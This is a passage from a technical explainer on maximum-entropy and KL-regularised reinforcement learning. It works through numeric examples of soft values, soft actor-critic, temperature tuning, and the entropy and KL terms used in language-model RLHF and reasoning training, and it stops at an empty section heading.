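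The cause is a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the ratio between the probabilities of two options stays the same whatever else is available. The Boltzmann policy has this property because the ratio depends only on the values of the two actions.

A soft agent has the same problem because its values depend on how its actions are listed. Suppose the corridor's single door has three handles, all of which open it, and the robot's software lists each handle as a separate action. At α = 0.5 the corridor is now worth 1.55, more than the hall with its two doors. At the fork, going left scores 1.49 and going right scores 1.21, so the robot now prefers the corridor to the hall, even though it can reach exactly the same places as before. Merging the three handles into one action would restore its preference for the hall.

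Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, propose to reward the entropy of the next state instead of the entropy of the action. When transitions are deterministic, the two are related by

H(next state) = H(action) − H(action given next state)

The last term measures redundancy as the uncertainty that remains about the action once the next state is known. For the three handles it is log 3, which cancels the bonus. For the hall it is zero if the two doors lead to different rooms, so the hall keeps its bonus of α log 2. Baram and colleagues developed approximate versions and tested them on an artificial environment with many redundant actions, Atari games and simulated robots.

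With this change, the bonus no longer depends on how actions are described, but it does depend on how states are described, so two rooms that differ only in their wallpaper count as two next states. When transitions are random, the entropy of the next state also includes randomness that the agent doesn't control. The agent would therefore earn a bonus for using a turnstile that opens one of two doors at random, which it wouldn't earn under action entropy.

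Routes in a road network can partly duplicate each other. In *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion*, Knies, Lorca and Melo (2021) consider the layout of Ziebart and colleagues' driving example, in which two of three equally good routes share a stretch of road. The logit model gives each route a probability of one third, which they call unrealistic. They prefer one half for the separate route and one quarter for each of the other two.

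The better answer depends on how much the two routes differ. If they split at the first junction and cross different districts, a driver could have separate reasons for liking each, and a probability of one third for each route is plausible. If they differ only in which side of one block they pass, they are nearly the same route, but the logit probabilities are still one third each.

### Charging for the size of the menu

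Fudenberg and Strzalecki correct the value of a menu by subtracting a charge that grows with the number of actions, n. With the scale of the shocks written as α, it becomes

V = α log Σ exp(Q(a)/α) − κ α log n

The parameter κ measures choice aversion. At κ = 0 the formula gives the ordinary soft value, and Fudenberg and Strzalecki call such an agent choice-loving. At κ = 1, the penalty exactly cancels the bonus for having n equally good actions. Above 1, the agent would give up some reward to avoid having a second action as good as the first.

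The charge is the same whichever action the agent takes within a menu, so it affects only earlier decisions about which menu to face. In one of Fudenberg and Strzalecki's examples, a student can go to college and later choose between two jobs, or start work and keep one job. If college and work are equally pleasant and all three jobs are equally good, then with α = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9 the student goes to college 65% of the time at κ = 0, 50% at κ = 1 and 35% at κ = 2.

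The condition for a new action to be welcome follows from the value of an added option. A new action that the agent would choose with probability p raises the log-sum-exp by −α log(1 − p). The charge rises by κ α log((n + 1)/n). The menu therefore improves only if

p > 1 − (n/(n + 1))^κ

With κ = 0, any positive probability of choosing the new action is enough. With κ = 1, the agent must choose it more often than a uniform random choice would. If the agent previously had only one action, the thresholds are 29% at κ = 0.5, 50% at κ = 1 and 75% at κ = 2.

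The correction also penalizes repeated decisions. In another of the paper's examples, a reader can subscribe to a magazine or decide about each issue separately, which lets them skip dull issues. A reader who would skip 20% of issues is more likely than not to subscribe once κ exceeds 0.32. For a reader who would skip half, the threshold is 1.

Knies and colleagues apply the charge to the recursive logit model, in which a driver chooses one road at a time and values each road partly by the logsum at its far end. They subtract κ log n at every junction with n outgoing roads. At κ = 1, the routes in their three-route network have probabilities of one half, one quarter and one quarter, which they consider sensible. However, these probabilities stay the same wherever the two less likely routes split, so the correction would also treat two almost entirely separate routes as one. The charge depends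 on the number of exits at a junction and takes no account of how much the roads beyond them overlap.

With a positive κ, a new road can leave drivers worse off even without congestion. Closing a road can also reduce traffic on routes that stay open, because it lowers the penalty at the junction the road led from, which draws drivers away from routes that avoid that junction. Knies and colleagues estimated κ from GPS records and concluded that drivers show choice aversion. But κ would also come out positive if drivers regarded overlapping routes as near-duplicates, whether or not they dislike having choices. Either way, the finding doesn't support the idea that drivers like junctions for their own sake.

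Other evidence about people counts against a value that always rises with the size of the menu. *Decision Conflict, Power Logit, and the Deferral Outside Option* (Gerasimou, 2026) cites an experiment in which some doctors were willing to prescribe a drug when it was the only one available, but prescribed nothing when a second drug was also available. In the simplest version of the paper's model, the probability of choosing an item is the square of its logit probability, and the probability left over after adding up all the items is the probability of putting off the decision. A person in this model therefore always takes an item offered alone, but puts off choosing between two equally good items half the time.

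### Randomness relative to a reference policy

A different correction replaces entropy with a penalty for departing from a reference policy, π₀. In language-model training, the reference is usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The agent maximises

Σ π(a) Q(a) − α KL(π ‖ π₀)

The derivation of the log-sum-exp carries over once each weight exp(Q(a)/α) is multiplied by π₀(a), and the result is

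V = α log Σ π₀(a) exp(Q(a)/α)

This KL form is the logarithm of an average, whereas the entropy form is the logarithm of a sum. If the reference is uniform over n actions, the KL divergence equals log n − H(π), so the KL form is lower than the entropy form by α log n at each step. This subtraction is the choice-aversion correction with κ = 1. Fudenberg and Strzalecki interpret this case as a penalty for attention, which the agent incurs when it steers towards better actions but not when it acts at random.

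An average cannot exceed its largest term, so in the KL form a set of actions is never worth more than its best action. The hall and the corridor are both worth 1, and at the fork, going left is worth 1.0 to the robot and going right is worth 0.9. At every temperature, four continuations worth 0.9 each are together worth 0.9, which is less than a single continuation worth 1.0.

The KL form keeps some preference for options. Suppose two rooms have four doors each, where a good door is worth 1 and a bad one 0. At α = 0.5 and with a uniform reference, a room with three good doors is worth 0.88 and a room with one good door 0.48, although both have a plain value of 1. The entropy form adds 0.69 to each room's value, so the difference is still 0.40. The KL form's value depends on the share of the reference policy's probability that falls on good actions, so adding a bad door lowers a room's value.

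The KL form can also handle duplicates, if whoever sets the reference recognises them. When the red bus is replaced by a red bus and a blue bus that share its old reference probability, the sum inside the logarithm does not change. With a reference that is uniform over labels, duplicates can change the value. For example, with α = 0.5, a menu of one action worth 1 and one worth 0 has a value of 0.72. Listing the good action twice raises that to 0.83, and listing the bad one twice lowers it to 0.57. Somebody must therefore still judge which actions count as distinct, though the reference makes that judgement explicit.

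For continuous actions, entropy can be negative and changes with the unit of measurement, as in the earlier torque example. The effect of units can be large. If a controller sets six joint angles, expressing them in degrees instead of radians adds 4.05 nats per joint, or 24.3 in total. At α = 0.2, this raises the entropy bonus for the same movements by 4.9 at every step. Using KL divergence from a reference policy removes both problems, because it compares two densities in the same units, so the conversion factor cancels, and it is never negative.

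### When the constant changes behaviour

Subtracting α log n at every step does not change the policy if every state has the same number of actions and the agent cannot affect how long the run lasts, because all the alternatives then lose the same amount. Under the same conditions, changing the units of continuous actions does not change the policy either.

The first condition fails when states have different numbers of available actions. In the earlier comparison between a region with three equally good actions at every step and a region with two, the three-action region's value is 8.1 higher under the entropy form at α = 0.2 and γ = 0.99. Under the KL form with a uniform reference in each state, the two regions have equal value.

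The second condition fails when the agent can end the run. At the same temperature and discount, choosing forever between two harmless actions was worth 13.9 under the entropy form, while finishing was worth 1. Under the KL form, the endless choice is worth 0, so the agent has a reason to finish.

The constant can also do harm in the opposite direction. Suppose a machine has four buttons. The first gives a reward of 0.2 and keeps the machine running, and the other three give no reward and end the run. Always pressing the first button has a plain value of 20 at γ = 0.99. With an entropy bonus at α = 0.2, the best policy presses it practically every time. In the KL form with a uniform reference, always pressing it incurs a penalty of 0.2 × log 4 ≈ 0.28 per step, which is more than the reward of 0.2. The best policy then presses it only 67% of the time, and the run lasts about three steps.

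## How soft Q-learning and soft actor-critic learn soft values

The examples so far assumed that the agent knows the value of every action. In practice it has to estimate these values from experience, usually with neural networks because there are too many states to list in a table. Soft Q-learning and soft actor-critic (SAC) do this for the maximum-entropy objective. Both include the entropy bonus in the values that the network learns, so its weights encode the preference for open options. Other popular algorithms also reward randomness but leave the bonus out of the learned values.

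### Soft Q-learning

With a finite list of actions, soft Q-learning repeats four steps:

1. The agent takes an action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α) and stores the transition (state, action, reward and next state) in a replay buffer.
2. It draws a random batch of old transitions from the buffer.
3. For each transition it computes a target, y = r + γ α log Σ exp(Q̄(s′, b)/α), where the sum runs over the actions b available in the next state.
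4. It adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between Q(s, a) and y.

Q̄ is the target network, an older copy of Q that the algorithm updates only occasionally. If one network supplied both the prediction and the target, every update to it would also change the target, which can make training unstable.

Ordinary deep Q-learning uses the same procedure with a maximum in place of the log-sum-exp. In *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017) switched to the log-sum-exp by changing one line of an existing program, and tested it on Atari games with two runs per game. At a temperature of 0.1, the version with an entropy bonus did slightly better than ordinary Q-learning. A version with a KL penalty against a uniform reference did worse, although the two targets differ only by a constant. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel concede that this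 constant, which rewards longer games, may explain all of the improvement. The test therefore shows that the constant matters in practice, but gives little evidence that the agents benefited from keeping options open.

### Why continuous actions are harder

When actions are continuous, as with motor torques, the sum over actions in the target becomes an integral. *Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning via Energy-Based Normalizing Flow* (Chao, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes two resulting problems. The integral has no closed-form solution when Q is an arbitrary network, and sampling actions with probability density proportional to exp(Q/α) requires a slow approximate procedure each time the agent acts.

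Haarnoja and colleagues estimate the integral by importance sampling. They draw several actions from a known distribution, divide each exp(Q/α) by the probability density of drawing that action, average the results and take the logarithm. The division corrects for actions that the distribution produces too often. Drawing actions uniformly works less well as the number of motors grows, because almost every sample is a bad action, so they prefer to draw from the current policy. If that policy were exactly the Boltzmann policy, one sample would be enough, because Q(a) − α log π(a) would equal the soft value for every action.

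To draw actions quickly, soft Q-learning trains a second network that turns random noise into actions. The training rule, Stein variational gradient descent, moves a group of sampled actions towards higher Q while pushing them away from one another, so that they spread over the good actions. Without the repulsion, the network would learn only the single best action, and its update would match that of DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an earlier algorithm whose actor has no randomness of its own.

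This second network, the sampler, resembles an actor, but the Q-network is trained to estimate the values of the best policy, not the sampler's. The sampler only approximates the best policy, so convergence depends on how good the approximation is, as Haarnoja and colleagues point out in the first SAC paper.

### Soft actor-critic

SAC avoids the integral by estimating the soft value of the policy that the actor currently follows. For any fixed policy, the soft value of a state is the average of Q(s, a) − α log π(a|s) over the actions the policy takes. A single sampled action gives an unbiased estimate of that average. The critic's target is

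y = r + γ [ min(Q̄₁(s′, a′), Q̄₂(s′, a′)) − α log π(a′|s′) ]

Here the current actor supplies a fresh action a′ for the next state, so the stored transitions remain usable after the policy has changed.

*SACn* (2025), which adapts SAC to multi-step targets, lists five networks in the original algorithm: an actor, two critics, and a slowly changing copy of each critic. In Haarnoja and colleagues' settings, each update moves the copies 0.5% of the way towards the current critics. Using two critics counters overestimation. An actor that searches for high values will find actions that one critic has overrated, but a second critic is unlikely to make exactly the same mistakes. Haarnoja and colleagues found that SAC could still learn difficult tasks with a single critic, including control of a 21-dimensional simulated humanoid, but learned considerably faster with two.

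The actor then changes its probabilities to reduce the average of

α log π(a|s) − Q(s, a)

The log-sum-exp derivation shows that this average equals α times the KL divergence from the actor to the Boltzmann policy, minus a term that doesn't depend on the actor. Reducing the average therefore moves the actor towards the Boltzmann policy, which is proportional to exp(Q/α). *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) points out that the entropy bonus for the current choice, which Q leaves out, enters in this actor update.

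In the usual version, the actor's network outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution, and a squashing function keeps actions within fixed limits. Each action is a smooth function of the state and random noise, so the algorithm can calculate how a small change in the actor's weights would alter the critic's rating.

Haarnoja and colleagues prove that alternating between the two updates converges to the best policy that the actor can represent. The proof requires a finite set of actions and exact evaluation, so it doesn't cover neural networks.

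The critic's value can leave out options that a Gaussian actor cannot represent. The soft value of the actor's policy is lower than the log-sum-exp by α times the KL divergence between the actor and the Boltzmann policy. Suppose a robot can steer to the left or right of a pillar, and the good steering angles form two equal, widely separated, bell-shaped clusters. The best Gaussian covers only one cluster, so the divergence is log 2 and the critic's value is too low by α log 2, the amount the second cluster would have added.

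With a Gaussian actor, the critic's values therefore mainly reflect how much small variation in action a state allows, and largely leave out the value of choosing between distinct alternatives in a single step. Such alternatives can still add to a state's value if the robot reaches them gradually, through small random movements over several steps.

### One critic update in numbers

The robot at the fork is again the example, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. If its critics have so far learned only plain values, they assign 0.90 to going right. The replay buffer supplies a transition in which the robot went right, received no reward and entered the hall with two equally good doors.

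1. The actor picks one of the doors. It chooses each with a probability of one half, so −α log π is 0.35.
2. The two target critics rate this door at 1.00 and 1.06, and the algorithm takes the smaller value.
3. The target is 0 + 0.9 × (1.00 + 0.35) = 1.21.
4. The old estimate is 0.31 too low. If the update closes a tenth of the gap, the new estimate is 0.93.

Repeated updates bring the estimate to 1.21. The value of an action at the fork now includes the bonus from the hall, and the critic stores reward and entropy together as one number.

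Further updates carry the bonus back another step. We can add an entrance from which the robot can only walk to the fork, without a reward. When the critic's estimate for going right rises from 0.90 to 1.21, the soft value of the fork rises from 1.30 to 1.46, and the value of the entrance then rises from 1.17 to 1.32. This increase of 0.15 is about half the 0.31 increase in the estimate for going right, because the robot goes right only about half the time and the discount applies once more.

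How much of the bonus reaches the fork depends on what the actor does in the hall. If a partly trained actor picks one door 80% of the time, the sampled bonus averages 0.25 and SAC values the hall at 1.25. Soft Q-learning, drawing many samples from the same actor, would correct for the uneven choice and value the hall at 1.35. With one sample, its formula reduces to SAC's, and its estimate would also average 1.25. Chao and colleagues prove that soft Q-learning's estimate is larger whenever the two differ. The gap closes as the actor approaches the Boltzmann policy.

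### Automatic temperature tuning

The first version of SAC kept the temperature fixed, so the user had to tune it separately for each task. Even within one task, the size of the rewards changes as the policy improves. In their second paper, Haarnoja and colleagues let the user set a minimum average entropy, H̄, and have the algorithm find the temperature. The agent maximises ordinary return subject to this minimum, and α becomes the price of the constraint, meaning the return that the agent gives up for one more nat of entropy. After each batch, the algorithm makes the adjustment

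α ← α − λ (H − H̄)

where H is the current average entropy and λ is a small step size. The temperature falls when the actor is more random than required and rises when it is less random.

Haarnoja and colleagues set H̄ to −1 nat for each dimension of the action, which gives −6 for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. For a Gaussian, −1 nat corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.09, when each dimension of the action ranges from −1 to 1. This is close to the standard deviation of 0.1 for the noise that another algorithm, TD3 (twin delayed DDPG), adds to its actions to explore. Ball and Roberts (2021), in *OffCon³*, calculate that TD3's noise has an entropy of −0.884 nats per dimension.

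When the target entropy is negative, the average entropy bonus is a penalty, equal to 6α per step for HalfCheetah. The sign doesn't matter for option value if the agent cannot change the length of the run, as with other constants. The bonus is still 2α higher in a state where the actor's entropy is −4 nats than in one where it is −6.

The policy's entropy can differ between states because the constraint applies only to the average. Haarnoja and colleagues wanted the policy to explore more where the best action is uncertain and less where one action is clearly better. If the algorithm forced the same entropy in every state, the entropy bonus would be the same everywhere and would create no preference for keeping options open.

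Automatic tuning seldom removes the entropy bonus. In a fully observed task, some deterministic policy achieves the highest return, so an agent has no lasting reason to remain random unless it is rewarded for doing so. Ball and Roberts observed this with SVG(0), an algorithm that resembles SAC without the entropy terms, when the variance of its policy on HalfCheetah quickly fell towards zero. For the same reason, Haarnoja and colleagues expect the entropy constraint to hold with equality in most cases, and the temperature, which is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, is then normally positive. However, if a task has so many equally good actions that the actor stays above the required entropy without losing return, the temperature falls towards zero.

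A simple approximation shows why the temperature is usually small relative to the rewards. Near the best action a*, suppose that

Q(a) = Q(a*) − k(a − a*)²/2

where k measures how sharply the value falls away. The Boltzmann policy is then a Gaussian with variance α/k, and its randomness costs an average of α/2 per action dimension. The temperature is therefore twice the loss that the noise causes in each dimension. With a standard deviation of 0.09 and k = 10, it comes out at about 0.08. A task that punishes small errors more severely has a higher temperature.

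Even at such a low temperature, the bonuses in the critic can add up to a large total over a long run, as in the earlier examples with γ = 0.99.

### Entropy in the critic or only in the actor

SAC rewards entropy in two places. The critic's target includes the policy's entropy at the next state, and the actor's update includes the policy's entropy at the current state. Many algorithms include only the actor's entropy term.

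A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) is a well-known case. It is a policy-gradient method, which runs the policy and raises the probability of actions that led to better returns than expected. At every state it visits, A3C also pushes the policy towards higher entropy, but the returns themselves contain only task rewards. Schulman and colleagues compare this "naive" update with a "proper" one that counts later entropy. Written with an entropy bonus, the two are:

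- Entropy in the actor only: ∇log π(a|s) × [later rewards − V(s)] + α∇H(π(·|s))
- Entropy in the critic as well: ∇log π(a|s) × [later rewards and later entropy bonuses − V(s)] + α∇H(π(·|s))

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which to change the policy's weights, and V(s) is the critic's estimate of the quantity before it in the bracket. Schulman and colleagues note that the first update doesn't correctly follow the maximum-entropy objective, since it ignores how an action changes the entropy of later choices. Haarnoja and colleagues group PPO (proximal policy optimization), another widely used policy-gradient method, with A3C. Both use entropy to regularise the policy but do not maximise total entropy over time.

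The table illustrates the difference with the fork example. It shows how the robot behaves after training at α = 0.5, first with two equally good doors in the hall and then with ten.

| Where the bonus enters | Value of going right, two doors | Probability of going right | Value of going right, ten doors | Probability of going right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.90 | 0% | 0.90 | 0% |
| Actor only | 0.90 | 45% | 0.90 | 45% |
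| Actor and critic | 1.21 | 60% | 1.94 | 87% |

Going left is worth 1.0 in every case. With entropy in the actor only, the robot goes right 45% of the time because it randomises at the fork, and the number of doors in the hall has no effect. If it always took the action with the higher learned value, it would go left with entropy in the actor only and right with entropy in the critic.

Randomness can still affect which states an actor-only agent prefers. Its critic learns the returns of a policy that makes random mistakes, so it assigns lower values to states where mistakes lose more reward. Suppose we add a second door to the corridor, with nothing behind it. At α = 0.5 the robot opens the empty door 12% of the time, so an actor-only critic lowers the corridor's value from 1 to 0.88, while a critic that includes entropy raises it to 1.06.

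Ball and Roberts derive a similar effect for continuous actions. Gaussian noise with variance σ² changes the expected value by about σ²/2 times the curvature of Q, which is negative near a peak. An actor-only agent may therefore favour states where small errors in the action lose little value, and an additional good action can help it by making mistakes rarer. But apart from estimation errors, the value it learns for a state never exceeds the plain value under the best policy, whereas a soft value can.

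Scores on standard tasks show little about where the entropy enters the update. Schulman and colleagues compared the two updates on Atari games, using synchronous A3C with α = 0.01, three runs per game and 320 million frames of play. The version with later entropy scored the same or possibly better, even though they had tuned the settings for the other version. They did not examine which states the agents preferred. The bonus was also small, since a uniformly random choice among 18 actions adds only 0.03 at that temperature.

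Ball and Roberts compared SAC with TD3, which has no entropy bonus in its critic, on four simulated robots with matched settings and five runs each. SAC did better on one robot and TD3 on another, and the differences on the other two were not statistically significant. A more direct test is an ablation that removes −α log π from SAC's critic target and leaves the actor's update unchanged.

### The equivalence with policy gradients

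The difference between the two kinds of bonus doesn't follow the usual division between Q-learning and policy-gradient methods. Rearranging the earlier identity for the soft value gives

Q(s, a) = V(s) + α log π(a|s)

Any soft Q-network therefore determines both a policy and a state value. Schulman and colleagues substitute this expression into the squared error of soft Q-learning and differentiate. The resulting gradient has two parts: α times the policy gradient that includes entropy from later steps, which improves the policy, and the gradient of an ordinary squared error for V, which corrects V.

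The two methods thus make the same update on average if the actions come from the current Boltzmann policy. *A short variational proof of equivalence between policy gradients and soft Q* (2017) shows the narrower result that the two methods have the same solution at the optimum.

The equivalence also fixes the relative weight of the two parts. At α = 0.01, the correction to V has 100 times the weight of the policy gradient, whereas A3C-style training typically uses a weight of 0.5. A weight of 100 made learning unstable for both methods, so Schulman and colleagues rescaled the gradients. Their Q-learning method then closely matched A3C's learning dynamics.

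The proof includes later entropy bonuses in the returns, so it doesn't show that soft Q-learning is equivalent to A3C with its usual one-step bonus. A policy-gradient method can store option value in its critic, as soft Q-learning does, but only if its returns include those later bonuses.

### Flow and diffusion policies

Several recent algorithms replace SAC's Gaussian actor with a diffusion or flow model, which turns random noise into an action through a series of small steps. Such an actor can cover both clusters of steering angles around the pillar, so its critic can include the α log 2 that a Gaussian misses. However, the critic's target includes log π(a′|s′), which is easy to calculate for a Gaussian but takes a lot of computation for a model that reaches its action in many steps.

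*Mean Flow Policy Optimization* (Dong, Zhang and Cheng, 2026) keeps SAC's entropy term in the critic and trains an additional network to approximate the log-probability of actions. This network predicts how much the flow spreads out or compresses nearby actions on average, which determines how the probability density changes along the flow.

Their survey of related methods covers other ways to handle entropy. MaxEntDP estimates it by numerical integration, which is slow. DIME uses a lower bound on entropy, which becomes loose when the model takes only a few steps. A critic that relied on a loose bound would undervalue open options. SAC-Flow trains its policy within the SAC framework, using network architectures designed for sequences.

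Chao and colleagues' algorithm, MEow, has no separate actor. It uses a normalizing flow, a reversible network whose probabilities are easy to calculate. This one network provides the policy, the soft action values and the exact log-sum-exp, so MEow can compute the critic's target without estimating the soft value from samples.

Some methods with expressive policies make behaviour more varied without adding an entropy bonus to the critic's target. Dong and colleagues describe two diffusion methods, DACER and QSM, that explore by adding Gaussian noise to the actions they generate. A third, QVPO, trains its actor partly on uniformly random actions.

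## Entropy and KL terms in language-model training

The exact path formula requires deterministic transitions and no discount, and few robot tasks meet these conditions. Text generation comes much closer to meeting them. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *From r to Q* (2024) describes this as a decision problem in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token. The reward usually arrives once, when the text is complete, and there is usually no discount.

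Only one path leads to each sequence of tokens, because the state contains everything written before. Maximum-entropy training therefore doesn't favor sequences that can be reached by more paths, which is the bias GFlowNets were designed to avoid, although several token sequences can spell the same sentence. The maximum-entropy framework fits less well when a model converses or runs software, because users and tools write part of the text. Their replies are random, so the average over them belongs outside the logarithm.

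### The soft value of a prefix

When training uses a KL penalty, the reference policy is itself a language model, called the reference model. The soft value of an unfinished text, or prefix, is then

V(prefix) = α log E_ref[ exp(reward/α) ]

The average is over completions that the reference model would write. *Q♯* (2025) proves that when transitions are deterministic, the value can be computed without step-by-step recursion. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that without discounting, the per-token penalties sum to a penalty on the whole response.

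Suppose 10% of the reference model's completions of prefix A earn a reward of 1, as do 50% of its completions of prefix B, and the rest earn 0. At α = 0.1,

V(A) = 0.1 × log(0.1 × e¹⁰ + 0.9) = 0.77

V(B) = 0.1 × log(0.5 × e¹⁰ + 0.5) = 0.93

The best completion is worth 1 in both cases. The table also shows how often the best policy would choose B if the reference model chose each prefix half the time.

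| α | Value of A | Value of B | Probability of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.10 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 61% |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 83% |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 83% |

The values in the first row are the plain expected rewards when the reference model finishes the text. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) defines a prefix's value this way.

*Weak-to-Strong Search* (2024) describes the soft value as the expected final reward minus future KL penalties. Completing A correctly every time requires a KL divergence of log 10, or 2.3 nats, from the reference model, which gives a penalty of 0.23 at α = 0.1. For B, the divergence is log 2 and the penalty is 0.07. B has the higher soft value because success there requires a smaller change to the reference model.

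The value of open options in this setting therefore depends on their probability under the reference model, not on the number of strings. The values would be the same if A's 10% were spread over a thousand correct answers and B's 50% belonged to a single one. An entropy bonus instead depends on the number of strings. At α = 0.1 with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, ten tokens of random text receive an entropy bonus of 0.1 × 10 × log 50,000 = 10.8, while a correct answer receives a reward of 1, so the best policy would write gibberish.

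Even without a separate value network, the best policy contains information about soft values. *TreeBoN* (2024) gives the identity, for a token that earns no reward itself:

α log [ π(token) / π_ref(token) ] = V(prefix with the token) − V(prefix)

In the example, the text before the choice between A and B has a soft value of 0.88. Training raises the probability of B from 50% to 83%, and 0.1 × log(0.83/0.5) = 0.05, which equals the rise in value from 0.88 before the choice to 0.93 after B. The identity holds only for the exact optimum of the penalised objective. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) warns that the token probabilities of an arbitrary model need not satisfy it.

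### Where the penalty enters

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model trained on people's preferences scores each response, and PPO then trains the language model to produce higher-scoring responses. PPO implementations add the score at the end of the response and subtract a penalty of α log(π/π_ref) at each token. A value head, an extra output that estimates the value of each prefix, learns to predict the total reward, so its estimates include option value in the KL sense. At the start of training, when the model still equals the reference, a correct value head gives A a value of 0.10 and B a value of 0.50. For the fully trained policy at α = 0.1, the values would be 0.77 and 0.93. Generating text requires only the policy, so after training the value head matters only through its earlier effect on the policy.

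GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has no value head. It samples several responses to the same prompt and scores each one by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in a response receives the same score. Any KL term is a separate part of the loss that pulls the token probabilities at each visited prefix towards the reference model's. Later penalties don't affect the scores of earlier tokens, so GRPO resembles an algorithm with an entropy term only in the actor's loss.

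The difference affects the choice between A and B. Early in training, GRPO raises the probability of B because more of the sampled responses through B are correct. Once the model almost always succeeds from both prefixes, their scores are nearly equal, and the KL term pulls the probability of B back towards 50%. The same penalty inside the reward would hold it at 83%. Without a KL term, nothing pulls the probability back, and its final value depends on how training happened to go.

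| Recipe | Where the term enters | Network that stores soft values |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a per-token KL penalty | Reward and value targets | Value head |
| RLOO with the penalty in the reward | Reward of the whole response | None |
| GRPO with a KL or entropy loss | Update at the current token | None |
| GRPO without either term | Nowhere | None |
| Soft Q-learning on tokens | Action values | Q-network |

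RLOO also has no value head, but its reward covers the whole response, including the penalty, so its updates account for later penalties. The policy can therefore learn to prefer B without a network that estimates B's value. *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement* (2024) is an example of the last recipe and starts a soft Q-network from a copy of the language model.

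Practice differs between preference training and training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) say that RLHF implementations include the KL penalty in the reward as standard. For checkable problems, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, set the reference KL penalty to zero by default. They state that most recent work uses neither an entropy nor a KL term, and cite four examples.

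The practice is not universal. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites work that favours keeping the KL penalty because it preserves entropy and stabilises learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training runs, recommends limiting updates to particular tokens rather than applying an entropy bonus to all tokens. Developers of commercial models may use different methods from these published ones.

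### Replacing the reference model with an entropy bonus

Çağatan and Akgün tested whether an entropy bonus could replace the KL penalty in RLHF. They had reason to expect it might, because SimPO, a method that learns from a fixed set of preferred and rejected responses, succeeds without a reference model. They also show that SimPO's objective follows from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning once two practical adjustments are added.

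They trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. The training method was RLOO. The maximum-entropy reward was the reward model's score plus

−(α/length) × log π(response)

Dividing by length stops the model from getting a larger bonus by writing longer summaries. The experiments used six coefficients from 0.01 to 0.5, and GPT-4o-mini compared the resulting summaries with reference summaries.

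At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, every maximum-entropy model overoptimised, exploiting errors in the reward model while its summaries got worse. Runs with a KL penalty were stable at that rate. At a tenth of that rate, the 1-billion-parameter maximum-entropy model trained stably and improved, but it did about as well with the entropy coefficient at zero. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was also stable at the lower rate. The 2.8-billion-parameter model failed at all six coefficients, even at a twentieth of the original rate, and never beat the model it started from.

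The entropy bonus fell during stable runs and rose during failing ones. Çağatan and Akgün explain this by the bonus's inability to pull a drifting model back towards the reference, as a KL penalty does. The penalty grows as the model departs from the reference, whereas the bonus rewards a response more as its probability shrinks, wherever the model has drifted. Limiting the size of each update much more tightly did not stabilise the 2.8-billion model. Reversing the sign, so that the reward favoured low entropy, stabilised the 1-billion model at 10⁻⁶, but no setting worked reliably for the 2.8-billion one.

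The summaries were at most 53 tokens long, and each setting had only one run, so the odd behaviour of the middle-sized model is hard to interpret. Still, the failures are consistent with the string-counting problem. Text has far more bad continuations than good ones, and an entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading probability over both.

### Entropy collapse in reasoning models

Training without either term produces the opposite problem. Cui and colleagues trained 11 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and coding problems. In every run, the average entropy per token fell steeply at the start and then approached zero. The first 200 of 2,400 updates accounted for 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain, and the first 800 accounted for 94% and 93%.

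They found that accuracy R and entropy H followed a simple curve,

R = −a exp(H) + b,

where a and b depend on the model and its training data. Accuracy therefore has a ceiling of b − a, which the model reaches when its entropy runs out. For Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of 0.9% in mathematics and 1.2% in coding.

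Low entropy need not mean that correct answers have disappeared, since a model also becomes less random when it stops making mistakes. But ordinary policy-gradient training narrows the choice among correct answers too. Cui and colleagues show that, in a simple model where every action has its own adjustable score, or logit, each update changes the logit by

learning rate × π(action) × advantage

The advantage is how much better the action did than average. Two equally correct answers have the same advantage, but the more probable one gets the larger increase in probability.

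The effect is large. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 60% of the time, another correct answer 10% of the time and a wrong answer 30% of the time. The table compares two kinds of training once the probability of the wrong answer has fallen to 1%.

| | Common correct answer | Rare correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Best policy with a KL penalty (α ≈ 0.27) | 85% | 14% | 1% |
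| Ordinary policy gradient, no penalty | 96% | 3% | 1% |

The best policy with a KL penalty keeps the two correct answers in their original ratio of 6 to 1. The policy gradient raises the ratio to 33 to 1, and in this simple model further training slowly eliminates the rarer answer. Both answers receive the same reward, so the learning rule causes the narrowing.

Experiments on real models support this. *UloRL* (2025) attributes the fall in entropy to repeated training on tokens that appear in correct answers and that the model already predicts with high probability. Entropy rose in all three models tested when those tokens were excluded.

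Clipping also affects entropy. PPO and GRPO ignore an update that would push a token's probability too far from its value when the model generated the text, typically more than 20% up or down. A token at 1% can therefore rise only to about 1.2% before its updates stop, while a token at 90% can rise almost to certainty. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that removing the upper limit raised entropy and removing the lower limit reduced it. Suitable limits prevented entropy collapse without an entropy or KL term. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* reports that flattening the token probabilities when generating training text only delays the collapse.

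### Can training preserve entropy without losing accuracy?

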